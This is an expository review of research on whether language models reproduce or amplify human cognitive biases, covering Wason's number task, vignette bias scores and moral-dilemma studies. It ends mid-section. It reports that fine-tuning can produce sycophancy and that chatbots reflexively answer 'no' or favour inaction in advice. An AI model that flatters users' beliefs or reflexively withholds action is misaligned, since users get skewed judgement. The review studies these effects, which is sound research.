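# Human cognitive biases in conversational AI and their effect on scientific judgement

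## What the three biases are and how they are measured in language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that many people make in the same direction under the same conditions. Psychologists trace many such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that let people decide quickly and usually well enough. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) puts the number of documented biases at over 180. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained to predict text. It answers questions by producing likely continuations. The training text comes largely from people, and developers then tune the models using people's approval, so psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether models repeat human errors of judgement and whether users pick up those errors. This matters for science because researchers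 now use models to find papers, test hypotheses, summarise results and judge evidence. Availability bias, selection bias and confirmation bias are all directly relevant to that work.

### The three biases

Availability bias means judging something likely or important because it comes to mind easily. Vivid or recent events are easier to recall, and *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them in a prompt as events that "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are". A pharmacologist who has just read about one dramatic case of liver failure may overestimate how often a drug harms the liver, even with the trial data on her desk. A model has no striking experiences to recall, so for models the term means favouring what the training text mentions most, for instance naming the most famous trial of a drug when a less famous one answers the question better.

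Selection bias means drawing conclusions from evidence selected in a way that makes it unrepresentative. If journals reject trials that found no effect, a reviewer who pools only the published trials of an antidepressant will overestimate how well it works. One form is survivorship bias, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1943 in his work on damage to wartime aircraft. Analysts could inspect only the aircraft that returned, so they saw only damage that an aircraft could survive. The problem starts in the sample and becomes an error of judgement when the person interpreting it doesn't allow for how it was selected.

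Machine-learning papers also use "selection bias" to mean a model's preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to a preference for particular option labels, such as the letter A, and partly to an option's place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models instead avoided option D. This preference can distort test results, but this section uses "selection bias" only for bias that comes from unrepresentative evidence.

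Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) gives a medical example. A researcher believes that the lack of some substance in the blood is the only cause of a symptom. Whenever she induces the deficit, the symptom appears. Her results show that the deficit is enough to produce the symptom, but not that it is the only cause. To test that, she would have to look for patients who have the symptom but normal blood, which a researcher satisfied with her earlier results does not do. The definition covers both choosing which evidence to collect and deciding how much weight to give it, and the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

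### How a model could acquire a human bias

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has absorbed grammar and many facts. As *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) notes, it has also absorbed whatever biases the text contains.

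Pretraining could pass on biases in several ways. When people write down faulty reasoning, training rewards the model for predicting the faulty step. A finding repeated in ten thousand documents also influences training far more than a finding mentioned in only ten, whatever the quality of the two studies, which could easily lead to availability bias. The documents can also introduce selection bias, since a model cannot learn from unpublished trials.

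The second stage is fine-tuning, further training that turns the text predictor into a conversational assistant. Developers usually start by training the model on written instructions paired with good answers. People then compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. The example answers contain human reasoning, so they may contain human errors. If raters rate answers higher for agreeing with their own beliefs, the training may also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to believe.

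Researchers have tried to find out whether pretraining or fine-tuning contributes more to a model's biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after fine-tuning and reported that biases emerged in the fine-tuned versions. But fine-tuning might only have brought out biases that pretraining had already put there. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds. It then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same result.

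Fine-tuning still changed individual biases substantially, but not in a consistent direction. One of the 32 biases was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score for valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 with its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. All four models are small and old by 2026 standards. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the closed commercial models that most people use, because it requires access to a model's weights and to instruction data.

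### Wason's number task

The best-known experiment on confirmation bias is the number task that Peter Wason published in 1960, which several groups have since adapted for language models. Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between three numbers, and asked the student to find it. The student wrote down new sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said only whether each set conformed. Students were to announce a rule once they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so, and the student continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

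The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the opening example suggests a much narrower rule, and most students started from that. One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the numbers fit the rule, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. She announced two more rewordings of equal spacing before she tried 1-4-9 and found the rule after 17 minutes. A third-year student also began with three evenly spaced sets, but then tried 6-4-2, which did not fit, and 2-6-8, which was unevenly spaced and did fit. She found the rule in nine minutes without announcing a wrong one.

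Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced nothing. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for eleven models on a version of the task, counts 21 students who eventually got the rule right.

To find out what separated the two groups, Wason checked whether each set agreed or conflicted with the reasons the student had written down. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who began with a wrong rule. Of those 22, 15 had proposed no conflicting sets. The 22 had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets compared with 8. After the experimenter rejected a rule, the next set the student tried still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases.

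The set 6-4-2 breaks both the true rule and the guess "increasing by two," so the experimenter's "no" cannot refute that guess. Only a set that breaks the student's guess but fits the true rule can do so. Wason saw the task as a miniature scientific problem, in which each set of numbers corresponds to an experiment. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs unprompted when a situation does not look scientific. He considered a milder explanation for the students who announced only one wrong rule. They may have assumed that the example allowed a single right answer, as in the number puzzles of intelligence tests. He thought this could not explain the nine who went on to announce a second wrong rule.

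### When positive tests mislead

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) accept Wason's observations but dispute his explanation of them. They describe the students as relying on positive tests. A positive test tries a case that one's current hypothesis predicts will succeed, and a negative test tries a case that it predicts will fail. Someone who runs a positive test is not necessarily shielding the hypothesis, because the case may fail and refute it. Every set of numbers that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the positive tests that Wason's students ran could only succeed, though the students could not see why.

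The same behaviour would have exposed the mistake quickly if the hidden rule had been different. The table compares different true rules for a student whose guess is "increasing by two", using Klayman and Ha's examples.

| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Guess is narrower | No | Yes: 2-4-7 conforms |
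| Three even numbers | The two overlap | Yes: 1-3-5 does not conform | Yes: 4-6-2 conforms |
| Consecutive even numbers | Guess is broader | Yes: 1-3-5 does not conform | No |

Scientists seldom know in advance how their hypothesis relates to the truth. Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis under that uncertainty, and found that the answer depends on how common the phenomenon is. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 10 people, of whom 6 are ill. Four people inside the risk group are then healthy, and four people outside it are ill. Examining someone inside the group (a positive test) turns up a counterexample 4 times in 10, while examining someone outside it (a negative test) does so 4 times in 990. More generally, if the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there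 are, and p is their share of the whole, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative one. Positive tests therefore have the advantage whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most phenomena people investigate, such as schizophrenia, are rare in this sense.

This does not excuse Wason's students, whose guesses were narrower than the true rule, which made positive tests useless. But it limits what researchers can conclude from counting positive tests. A low ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests reflects a harmful habit if the hidden rule is broader than the likely guesses, but may reflect sound method if it is not. Researchers who give such tasks to models have had to choose their rules with this in mind. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of games in which the hidden rule concerns the meaning of words, uses only cases where the guess is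 narrower than the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues cite Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's ratio, arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad.

### Vignette tests and the bias score

Wason's task measures how people or models seek evidence. Researchers use vignette tests to study how they weigh evidence, and to study most other biases. A vignette test presents a short scenario in two versions that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduced 30,000 of these tests, covering 30 biases and 200 management decisions, and ran them on 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

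Their test for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, is the simplest example of the design. A marketing manager must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media, and the model picks one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control version asks only for the share. The changed version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The service and budget are the same in both versions, so a higher answer in the second can only come from the number 87.

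The test for confirmation bias gives the model a proposal and a list of arguments against it, then asks how many of the arguments are relevant. In one version the model has already decided on the proposal, and in the other it has not. If the model counts fewer objections as relevant after deciding, the decision has biased how it reads the evidence. The test for survivorship bias tells the model that between 90% and 95% of the good items in a pool share a certain characteristic, then asks how important that characteristic is for telling good items from bad. The control version adds that nearly the same percentage of the bad items share it, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The changed version omits that figure, as a sample of survivors would, though a careful reader would ask for it before giving the characteristic any weight.

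The two sets of answers yield a bias score. In the form that Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses, it is

s = k × (mean in changed version − mean in control version) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answer options and k is +1 or −1, the sign of the human bias on that item. The largest possible shift on a scale with n options is n − 1 steps, so s always lies between −1 and 1. Take a 7-point scale on which people are known to move upwards. If the model's answers average 4.0 in the control version and 5.2 in the changed version, the shift is 1.2 steps out of a possible 6, and s = 0.2. Had people been known to move downwards on that item, k would be −1 and the same answers would give −0.2. The confirmation test needs k = −1, because there the human tendency is to count fewer objections.

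Averaging matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version. In some of the earliest work, Talboy and Fuller gave each prompt only once per session to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, in March 2023 and again that August, when they added GPT-4. In March, Bard chose differently depending on whether a treatment's results were described as lives saved or as deaths, but in August it chose consistently. With only one answer per prompt, it is impossible to tell whether the model had improved or its answers differed by chance.

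Scores from different papers are not always comparable either. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift between two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. For answers of 4.0 and 5.2, the results are close (0.23 and 0.2). For answers of 1.0 and 2.2, the shift is the same size, but Malberg's formula gives 0.55 while Kraishan's still gives 0.2.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it may come from a model that ignores the irrelevant feature or from one that answers almost at random. The smallest model in Malberg's panel, Llama 3.2 1B, had surprisingly low scores for its size and failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. The score also doesn't measure whether an answer is right, since many vignettes have no right answer. Huang and colleagues define bias more strictly, as a systematic deviation from a computable answer, which suits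 problems in probability or logic better than decisions about budgets.

### Reproducing, amplifying and reversing a bias

Disputes about models and human bias are mostly about the size and sign of s. Suppose a group of people scores 0.2 on a set of vignettes. A model that scores about 0.2 on the same vignettes reproduces the bias, one that scores 0.1 shows a weaker form of it, and one that scores 0.4 amplifies it. A model that scores −0.2 reverses the bias, meaning the irrelevant feature still affects its answers, but in the opposite direction.

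Without a human comparison group, a study can measure only part of this. Kraishan gave 30 of Malberg's vignettes to seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The average score was +0.16 for anchoring and −0.34 for framing (the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses). The negative score counts as a reversal as long as people would move in the textbook direction on those items. The positive score could be any of the other three cases, because Kraishan tested no people. A score of 0.16 is amplification if people would have scored 0.05, but a much weaker bias than the human one if they would have scored 0.5.

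A human figure borrowed from the psychological literature does not fill the gap, because the size of a bias depends heavily on the item. In Kraishan's data the average score for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was −0.59, but scores varied so much across the five vignettes that the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. A comparison between people on one set of vignettes and models on another may therefore measure little except the difference between the sets. Standardised effect sizes, the usual way of comparing experiments in psychology, do not solve this problem. They divide a shift by the spread of the results, and the spread across a handful of models and settings is a different quantity from the spread across a few hundred people. Kraishan's standardised effect for anchoring is 1.89, which is very large by the conventions of psychology, for a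 shift of about one sixth of the scale. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same scenarios, instructions and answer options, and comparing the shifts directly.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "amplify", which authors use relative to different baselines. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* warns that models can amplify biases relative to their training text. Itzhak and colleagues write that fine-tuning can amplify biases relative to the same model before fine-tuning. Either claim could be true of a model that is less biased than the average person. The title of Marin-Llobet, Banaji and Lehr (2026), *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, makes the stronger claim that models are more biased than people, which depends on how people score on the same items.

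## The view that models amplify human bias

In a short commentary from July 2026, Arnau Marin-Llobet, Steven Lehr and Mahzarin Banaji make the broadest case that models are more biased than people. Banaji, a social psychologist at Harvard, has spent decades studying implicit bias, meaning associations with race, gender or age that affect people's judgements even when they sincerely reject them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues see the same split between stated views and judgements in models. They argue that bias in models is hidden, that it is larger than in people, that it grows from one generation of models to the next, and that users adopt it.

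### The argument and its three replies

Marin-Llobet and colleagues call a bias "hidden" when it appears in a model's decisions but not in its answers to direct questions. Their main example is a 2024 *Nature* study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. The models in that study described African Americans in positive terms when asked about them directly. But when the models were given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, they were more likely to assign the speaker of African American English to a lower-status job, to convict that speaker of a crime and to choose a death sentence. Marin-Llobet and colleagues partly blame alignment training, the fine-tuning that brings a model closer to human preferences. They think it teaches the model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the association behind its decisions intact. If they are right, tests that use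 direct questions would show progress where there has been little.

Proponents of this view cite a hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in which participants largely followed the racial preferences of a moderately biased system. They expect a feedback loop in which biased outputs shape people's decisions, and those decisions end up in the text and ratings that developers use to train the next model.

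A common objection is that models merely mirror their training text, in which case developers could solve the problem by cleaning the text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues give three replies:

1. The effects in models are typically larger than those in the training text and in the people who wrote it.
2. Models have biases that the training text cannot have contained. They tend to prefer text written by models to text written by people. In selection tasks with invented social groups, they also came to favour some groups over others, although the researchers had controlled the quality of the candidates.
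3. Many of the biases have grown with each generation of models.

Only the first reply bears directly on amplification. A preference for machine-written text is a new bias, not a larger version of a human one. Growth in a bias across model generations can also be mirroring. If people score 0.2 on a set of vignettes and successive models score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the models' bias is growing, but only towards the human level. The case for amplification therefore depends on comparisons with people.

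Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite three papers to show that models often exaggerate human biases in reasoning, as distinct from prejudices about social groups. One is a 2023 study of GPT-3 by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz. The other two appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025, and are the only ones of the three cited again in the reply about amplification.

### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

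The stronger of the two is about omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. A parent shows this bias by refusing a vaccine with a small risk when the disease is more dangerous. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas.

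Their Study 1 compared models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models either played the part of a participant or gave advice. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists them as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all since replaced by their developers. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, which set self-interest against the good of a group. On these the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or to report wrongdoing at work, which set the greater good against a moral rule. On these the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people. According to Dolan, the pattern held whether or not the action would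 have broken a moral rule, so strict rule-following does not explain this preference for inaction.

A model that answers "no" when asked whether it would report an employer may favour staying silent, or it may favour the word "no" whatever the question. Study 2, with 474 new participants, therefore presented the dilemmas in different but logically equivalent wordings. Someone who hates a job that helps many people could ask "Do I quit?" or "Do I stay?", and a consistent adviser who says "no" to one must say "yes" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" on both, so their advice changed with the wording, but they also still preferred inaction. Study 3 found both biases again with 491 participants and everyday problems adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Cheung and colleagues had registered their plans for Studies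 2 and 3 in advance, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it did not. On the Reddit problems, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings. The difference for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, roughly two to seven times as large.

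The word "amplify" fits only some of these results. On the moral dilemmas of Study 1, the models showed a larger version of a bias that people also have. But people showed almost no preference for inaction on the questions about helping others, and Dolan reports that they did not show the models' biases on the Reddit problems either, so in those cases there was little human bias to amplify. Cheung and colleagues describe the tendency to answer "no" as an additional bias that people do not share.

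Small formatting changes might also have produced some of the difference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements shifted when the labels of two options were changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements were untenable. That criticism applies less to Cheung's study, because the preference for inaction persisted after rewording and appeared across several prompting methods and three sets of problems.

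Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, object that 13 moral dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates, and that all of them involve the same conflict, between good consequences and moral rules. They built 218 pairs of scenarios covering ten kinds of moral conflict. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he will kill it only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell him. In the second, he will kill it unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times spares the deer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second, so the answers cannot come from a view about whether the deer should be killed.

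Across eight models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action instead, answering "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs. The newest model was Qwen3.5, which the team accessed in May 2026, and none of the eight was a leading company's most capable model at that time.

Lee and colleagues found the problem beyond Cheung's 13 dilemmas, but their results cannot show amplification because they compared models with one another and not with people. Inaction and "no" also coincide in every pair, so the test cannot separate the two biases, as Cheung's Study 2 was designed to do. The percentages also depend heavily on which scenarios are used. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which five simulated philosophers, each prompted to follow a different ethical tradition, disagreed in a consistent way.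 The average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on random samples from the full pool of 657.

### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

The second PNAS paper adapts a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. When people write an essay against their own view, their opinion often moves towards the essay's position. The shift is larger when they believe they chose the task freely, and small or absent when they were ordered to do it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues ran their version on GPT-4o in October 2024 (*Kernels of Selfhood*, the paper's preprint, 2025).

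In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution. The researchers then said the next task was unrelated and told the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. The model rated Putin on four 7-point scales. Its ratings were much higher after favourable essays than after hostile ones, with a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group) of 3.8.

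A second study, with 900 runs, varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. Half the prompts instructed the model to write a given kind of essay. The other half told it that it could choose freely, but that the researchers needed one kind more. The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 under orders and 4.2 with the apparent choice. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 political essays to check whether the "chosen" ones were more persuasive because they were better written. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

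In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Banaji and Lehr said the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a favourable essay than after choosing a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. These shifts are a quarter and a third of the full scale. The team found the same pattern with essays on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

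Lehr and colleagues call the effects far larger than any seen in people, but their study tested no people. Their human figures come from a 2011 review by Jared Kenworthy and colleagues of dissonance experiments that used other topics, tasks and scales. Cohen's *d*, which divides a shift by the spread of the ratings, also exaggerates the difference, because repeated runs of one model vary less than a group of people with different politics would. If GPT-4o's ratings typically varied by half a point and people's by 1.5 points, the same shift of 1.5 points would give a *d* of 3 for the model and 1 for the people. GPT-4o's shift might still be larger than people's, but finding out would require giving people the same essays and scales.

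Part of the effect also differs from the human pattern. People who write under orders usually shift little, but on the combined measure, the gap between favourable and hostile essays under orders was about three quarters of the gap with choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may have a simpler cause. A model predicts each word from everything earlier in the conversation, so 600 words of praise make further praise more likely. They attribute only the extra shift under apparent choice to something like human dissonance.

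Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argued for the simpler explanation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times, sometimes supplying the essay themselves instead of having the model write it. The ratings moved with the essay either way. Dissonance arises from one's own actions, so it cannot explain a shift toward an essay the model did not write. But their experiments did not compare giving the model a choice with ordering it to write the essay. They explained that difference only by arguing that models often react to arbitrary details of wording. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), who ran the first study, answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they presented new data against the criticism.

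If the model is responding to the text of the essay, it should be compared with people who have just read a persuasive essay, not with people who have written one. For scientific work, the undisputed part of the result may matter more. A model that has just drafted the case for a hypothesis might then overrate the evidence for it, which would be a form of confirmation bias. Neither team tested this, and the exchange concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

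### Where amplification would come from

A model that learned only to imitate its training text should show roughly as much bias as that text. If it shows more, the likely cause is a later stage of training. Cheung and colleagues tested this in their Study 4 by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot strongly preferred both inaction and "no", while the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

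Since all three share the same pretraining, the difference must come from what followed it. Centaur also shows that fine-tuning does not always produce these biases, and that the kind of material matters. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from training the model to behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should. The experiment fits that account but cannot confirm it, because chatbot training combines example answers with human ratings, and comparing finished models cannot separate their effects. The experiment also covers only one family of models.

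*Instructed to Bias* used a similar before-and-after design to test three model families for three biases. The clearest results concern the certainty effect, people's attraction to a sure gain. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The changed version multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average in both versions, but people tend to switch to the sure $3,000. The bias score is the increase in the share of answers choosing the $3,000 option from the control version to the changed one.

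The pretrained GPT-3 had a bias score of 0.00. A successor trained on example answers (instruction tuning) scored 0.24, and one also trained on human ratings scored 0.67. With instruction tuning, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral-7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 for T5. Belief bias also rose in all three families. The decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option changes the choice between two others, showed no consistent pattern. The fine-tuned T5 scored −0.18 or 0.20, depending on which product the decoy favoured.

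Of the three series, only GPT-3 separates training on example answers from training on human ratings, and its results suggest that the ratings added to the bias. But outsiders cannot check what else OpenAI changed between versions. The whole comparison also has two other problems. The researchers read the fine-tuned models' choices from the text those models wrote, but inferred the pretrained models' choices from the probabilities of the possible answers. And a pretrained model may score near zero only because it cannot do the task, which may also be true of the pretrained Llama in Cheung's Study 4.

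The later cross-training experiment by Itzhak and colleagues seems to point the other way. They gave each of two pretrained models both sets of instruction data, and the models' patterns of bias followed their pretraining. They measured how distinct the groups of models were with a silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Pretraining was clearly the better predictor, but it left much of the variation unexplained. To reduce computation, the team trained only a small set of added parameters and cut one of the instruction sets from 15 million examples to 350,000, so the experiment may understate what full fine-tuning can do.

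| Comparison | What stayed the same | What varied | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, Study 4 | Pretraining of Llama 3.1 | No fine-tuning, chatbot training or psychology data | Example answers from human ratings |
| *Instructed to Bias* | Model family | Fine-tuning present or absent | A new bias from one that fine-tuning brought out |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Fine-tuning method | Pretrained model and instruction data, in all four combinations | The effect of human ratings, which the main experiment left out |

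The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. The before-and-after comparisons test whether fine-tuning raises the level of a bias, while the cross-training experiment examines which models end up with similar patterns across 32 biases. Fine-tuning could raise many scores while pretraining determines which ones rise most. In Itzhak and colleagues' own figures, for example, fine-tuning greatly increased one bias in both OLMo and T5, despite their different pretraining. The tendency to reject an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is unbelievable rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5.

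None of this explains why a model would be more biased than people, and *Instructed to Bias* computed no bias scores for people. Human ratings are one possible explanation. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer advice to leave things as they are. A model trained to maximise approval would do best by giving that advice every time, so a mild preference among the raters would become an almost fixed rule in the model. This would fit the 99.25% in Cheung's results, but it is a conjecture.

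Song, Han and Goodman (2026) also name biased raters as a cause of amplification in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They trace another bias to the usual model design, in which a model processes each word using only the words before it. This design favours some positions in a text regardless of content. Cleaner training text would not remove such a bias, which supports the second reply of Marin-Llobet and colleagues.

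### How far the cited evidence reaches

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five works for their claim that models amplify bias. Cheung's study clearly tested people on the same items as the models, but Lehr's did not. The dialect research supports a less direct comparison, between what models do and what people admit to. The stereotypes behind the models' judgements are described in the commentary as "more negative than anything contemporary humans willingly say", but Banaji's own research has shown that people's statements understate their biases. A fourth work, by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, concerns image generators. The fifth, by Lehr, Yash Lothe and Banaji, concerns judgements of character from faces and was still in press when the commentary appeared. Banaji told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that early results from her laboratory's work on faces suggested some systems were far more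 easily swayed than people.

The commentary is also mostly about subjects other than errors in handling scientific evidence. Nine of its 15 references deal with bias about social groups, two with models' preference for their own or other models' writing, and one with persuading models to comply with harmful requests. The other three are Cheung's study of moral dilemmas, Lehr's study of essays and the study of GPT-3. None of the 15 titles mentions availability, selection or confirmation bias. The closest is the paper on invented groups by Addison Wu and colleagues, whose title attributes the new biases to "adaptive exploration". A model that keeps returning to whatever has worked so far learns little about the alternatives, so it draws conclusions from an unrepresentative sample.

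Whether the argument extends to those three biases depends on what causes the amplification. If raters reward caution, fine-tuning could easily strengthen a preference for inaction, and if they reward answers that confirm their own opinions, it could strengthen confirmation bias. It is harder to see why raters would reward a model for overlooking unpublished trials, since most of them would never notice the omission.

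The claim that bias grows across generations has the narrowest support. All five references for it concern social bias. For omission bias, Lee and colleagues found that larger models did better within each family they tested:

- Gemma 3 fell from 55% with 12 billion parameters to 30% with 27 billion.
- Llama 3.1 fell from 49% with 8 billion to 11% with 70 billion.
- Qwen3.5 fell from 27% with 9 billion to 17% with 27 billion.

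Newer models are not always larger, but developers have often made them so, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues themselves write that hidden biases grow as models scale. Kraishan's vignette results for newer models also fit poorly with a general rise in bias, as they include scores in the opposite direction to the usual human bias.

Cheung and colleagues come closest to testing successive models against people. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported results for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 on 22 dilemmas, again with 285 people. Those models also preferred inaction more strongly than the people did, and all except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". The bias persisted from one set of models to the next, but over so short a period that is weaker evidence than a measured increase would be.

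## The view that models err differently from people

Some researchers think many of a model's errors differ from human ones, rather than being larger copies of them as the case for amplification holds. In their results, some human biases barely appear in models, some seem to run in the opposite direction, and a few are strong. If this is right, the fact that people make an error is weak evidence that a model will make it too.

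### Errors that faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The early evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten of them, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 200 new puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. It also gave 455 people four of the puzzles each. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it took to fill half the cave. The answer is 59 days, but many people say 30. Of the 200 puzzles, 150 were mathematical, like this one. The other 50 contained a false premise, like the trick question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark.

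On the mathematical puzzles, the results were:

| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As the models became able to follow the questions, they began to give the wrong answers the questions were designed to prompt, and the best GPT-3 models did so more often than people. The error largely disappeared with ChatGPT. Correct answers to the false-premise questions similarly rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 88% for ChatGPT-4. A study could therefore conclude that models make a human error more often than people do, or hardly at all, depending on which of one company's models it tested.

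Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size explains the change, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for conversation. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, which explains part of the change. But when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 dropped only from 95% to 88%.

Here, fine-tuning was associated with fewer errors, whereas *Instructed to Bias* found that it made models more drawn to a sure gain. The type of question may explain the difference. The bat puzzle has a right answer that raters can check, so training on their ratings should favour that answer. A choice between two gambles has no answer that every rater would accept, so the raters' own tastes can have more influence.

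Models of that period also made mistakes that people rarely make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, checked whether wrong answers on classic reasoning tasks matched the known human error, and most did not. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, in 21.7% of cases. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of a human bias unless the researcher checks which wrong answer the model gave.

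### Which biases are weak and which are strong

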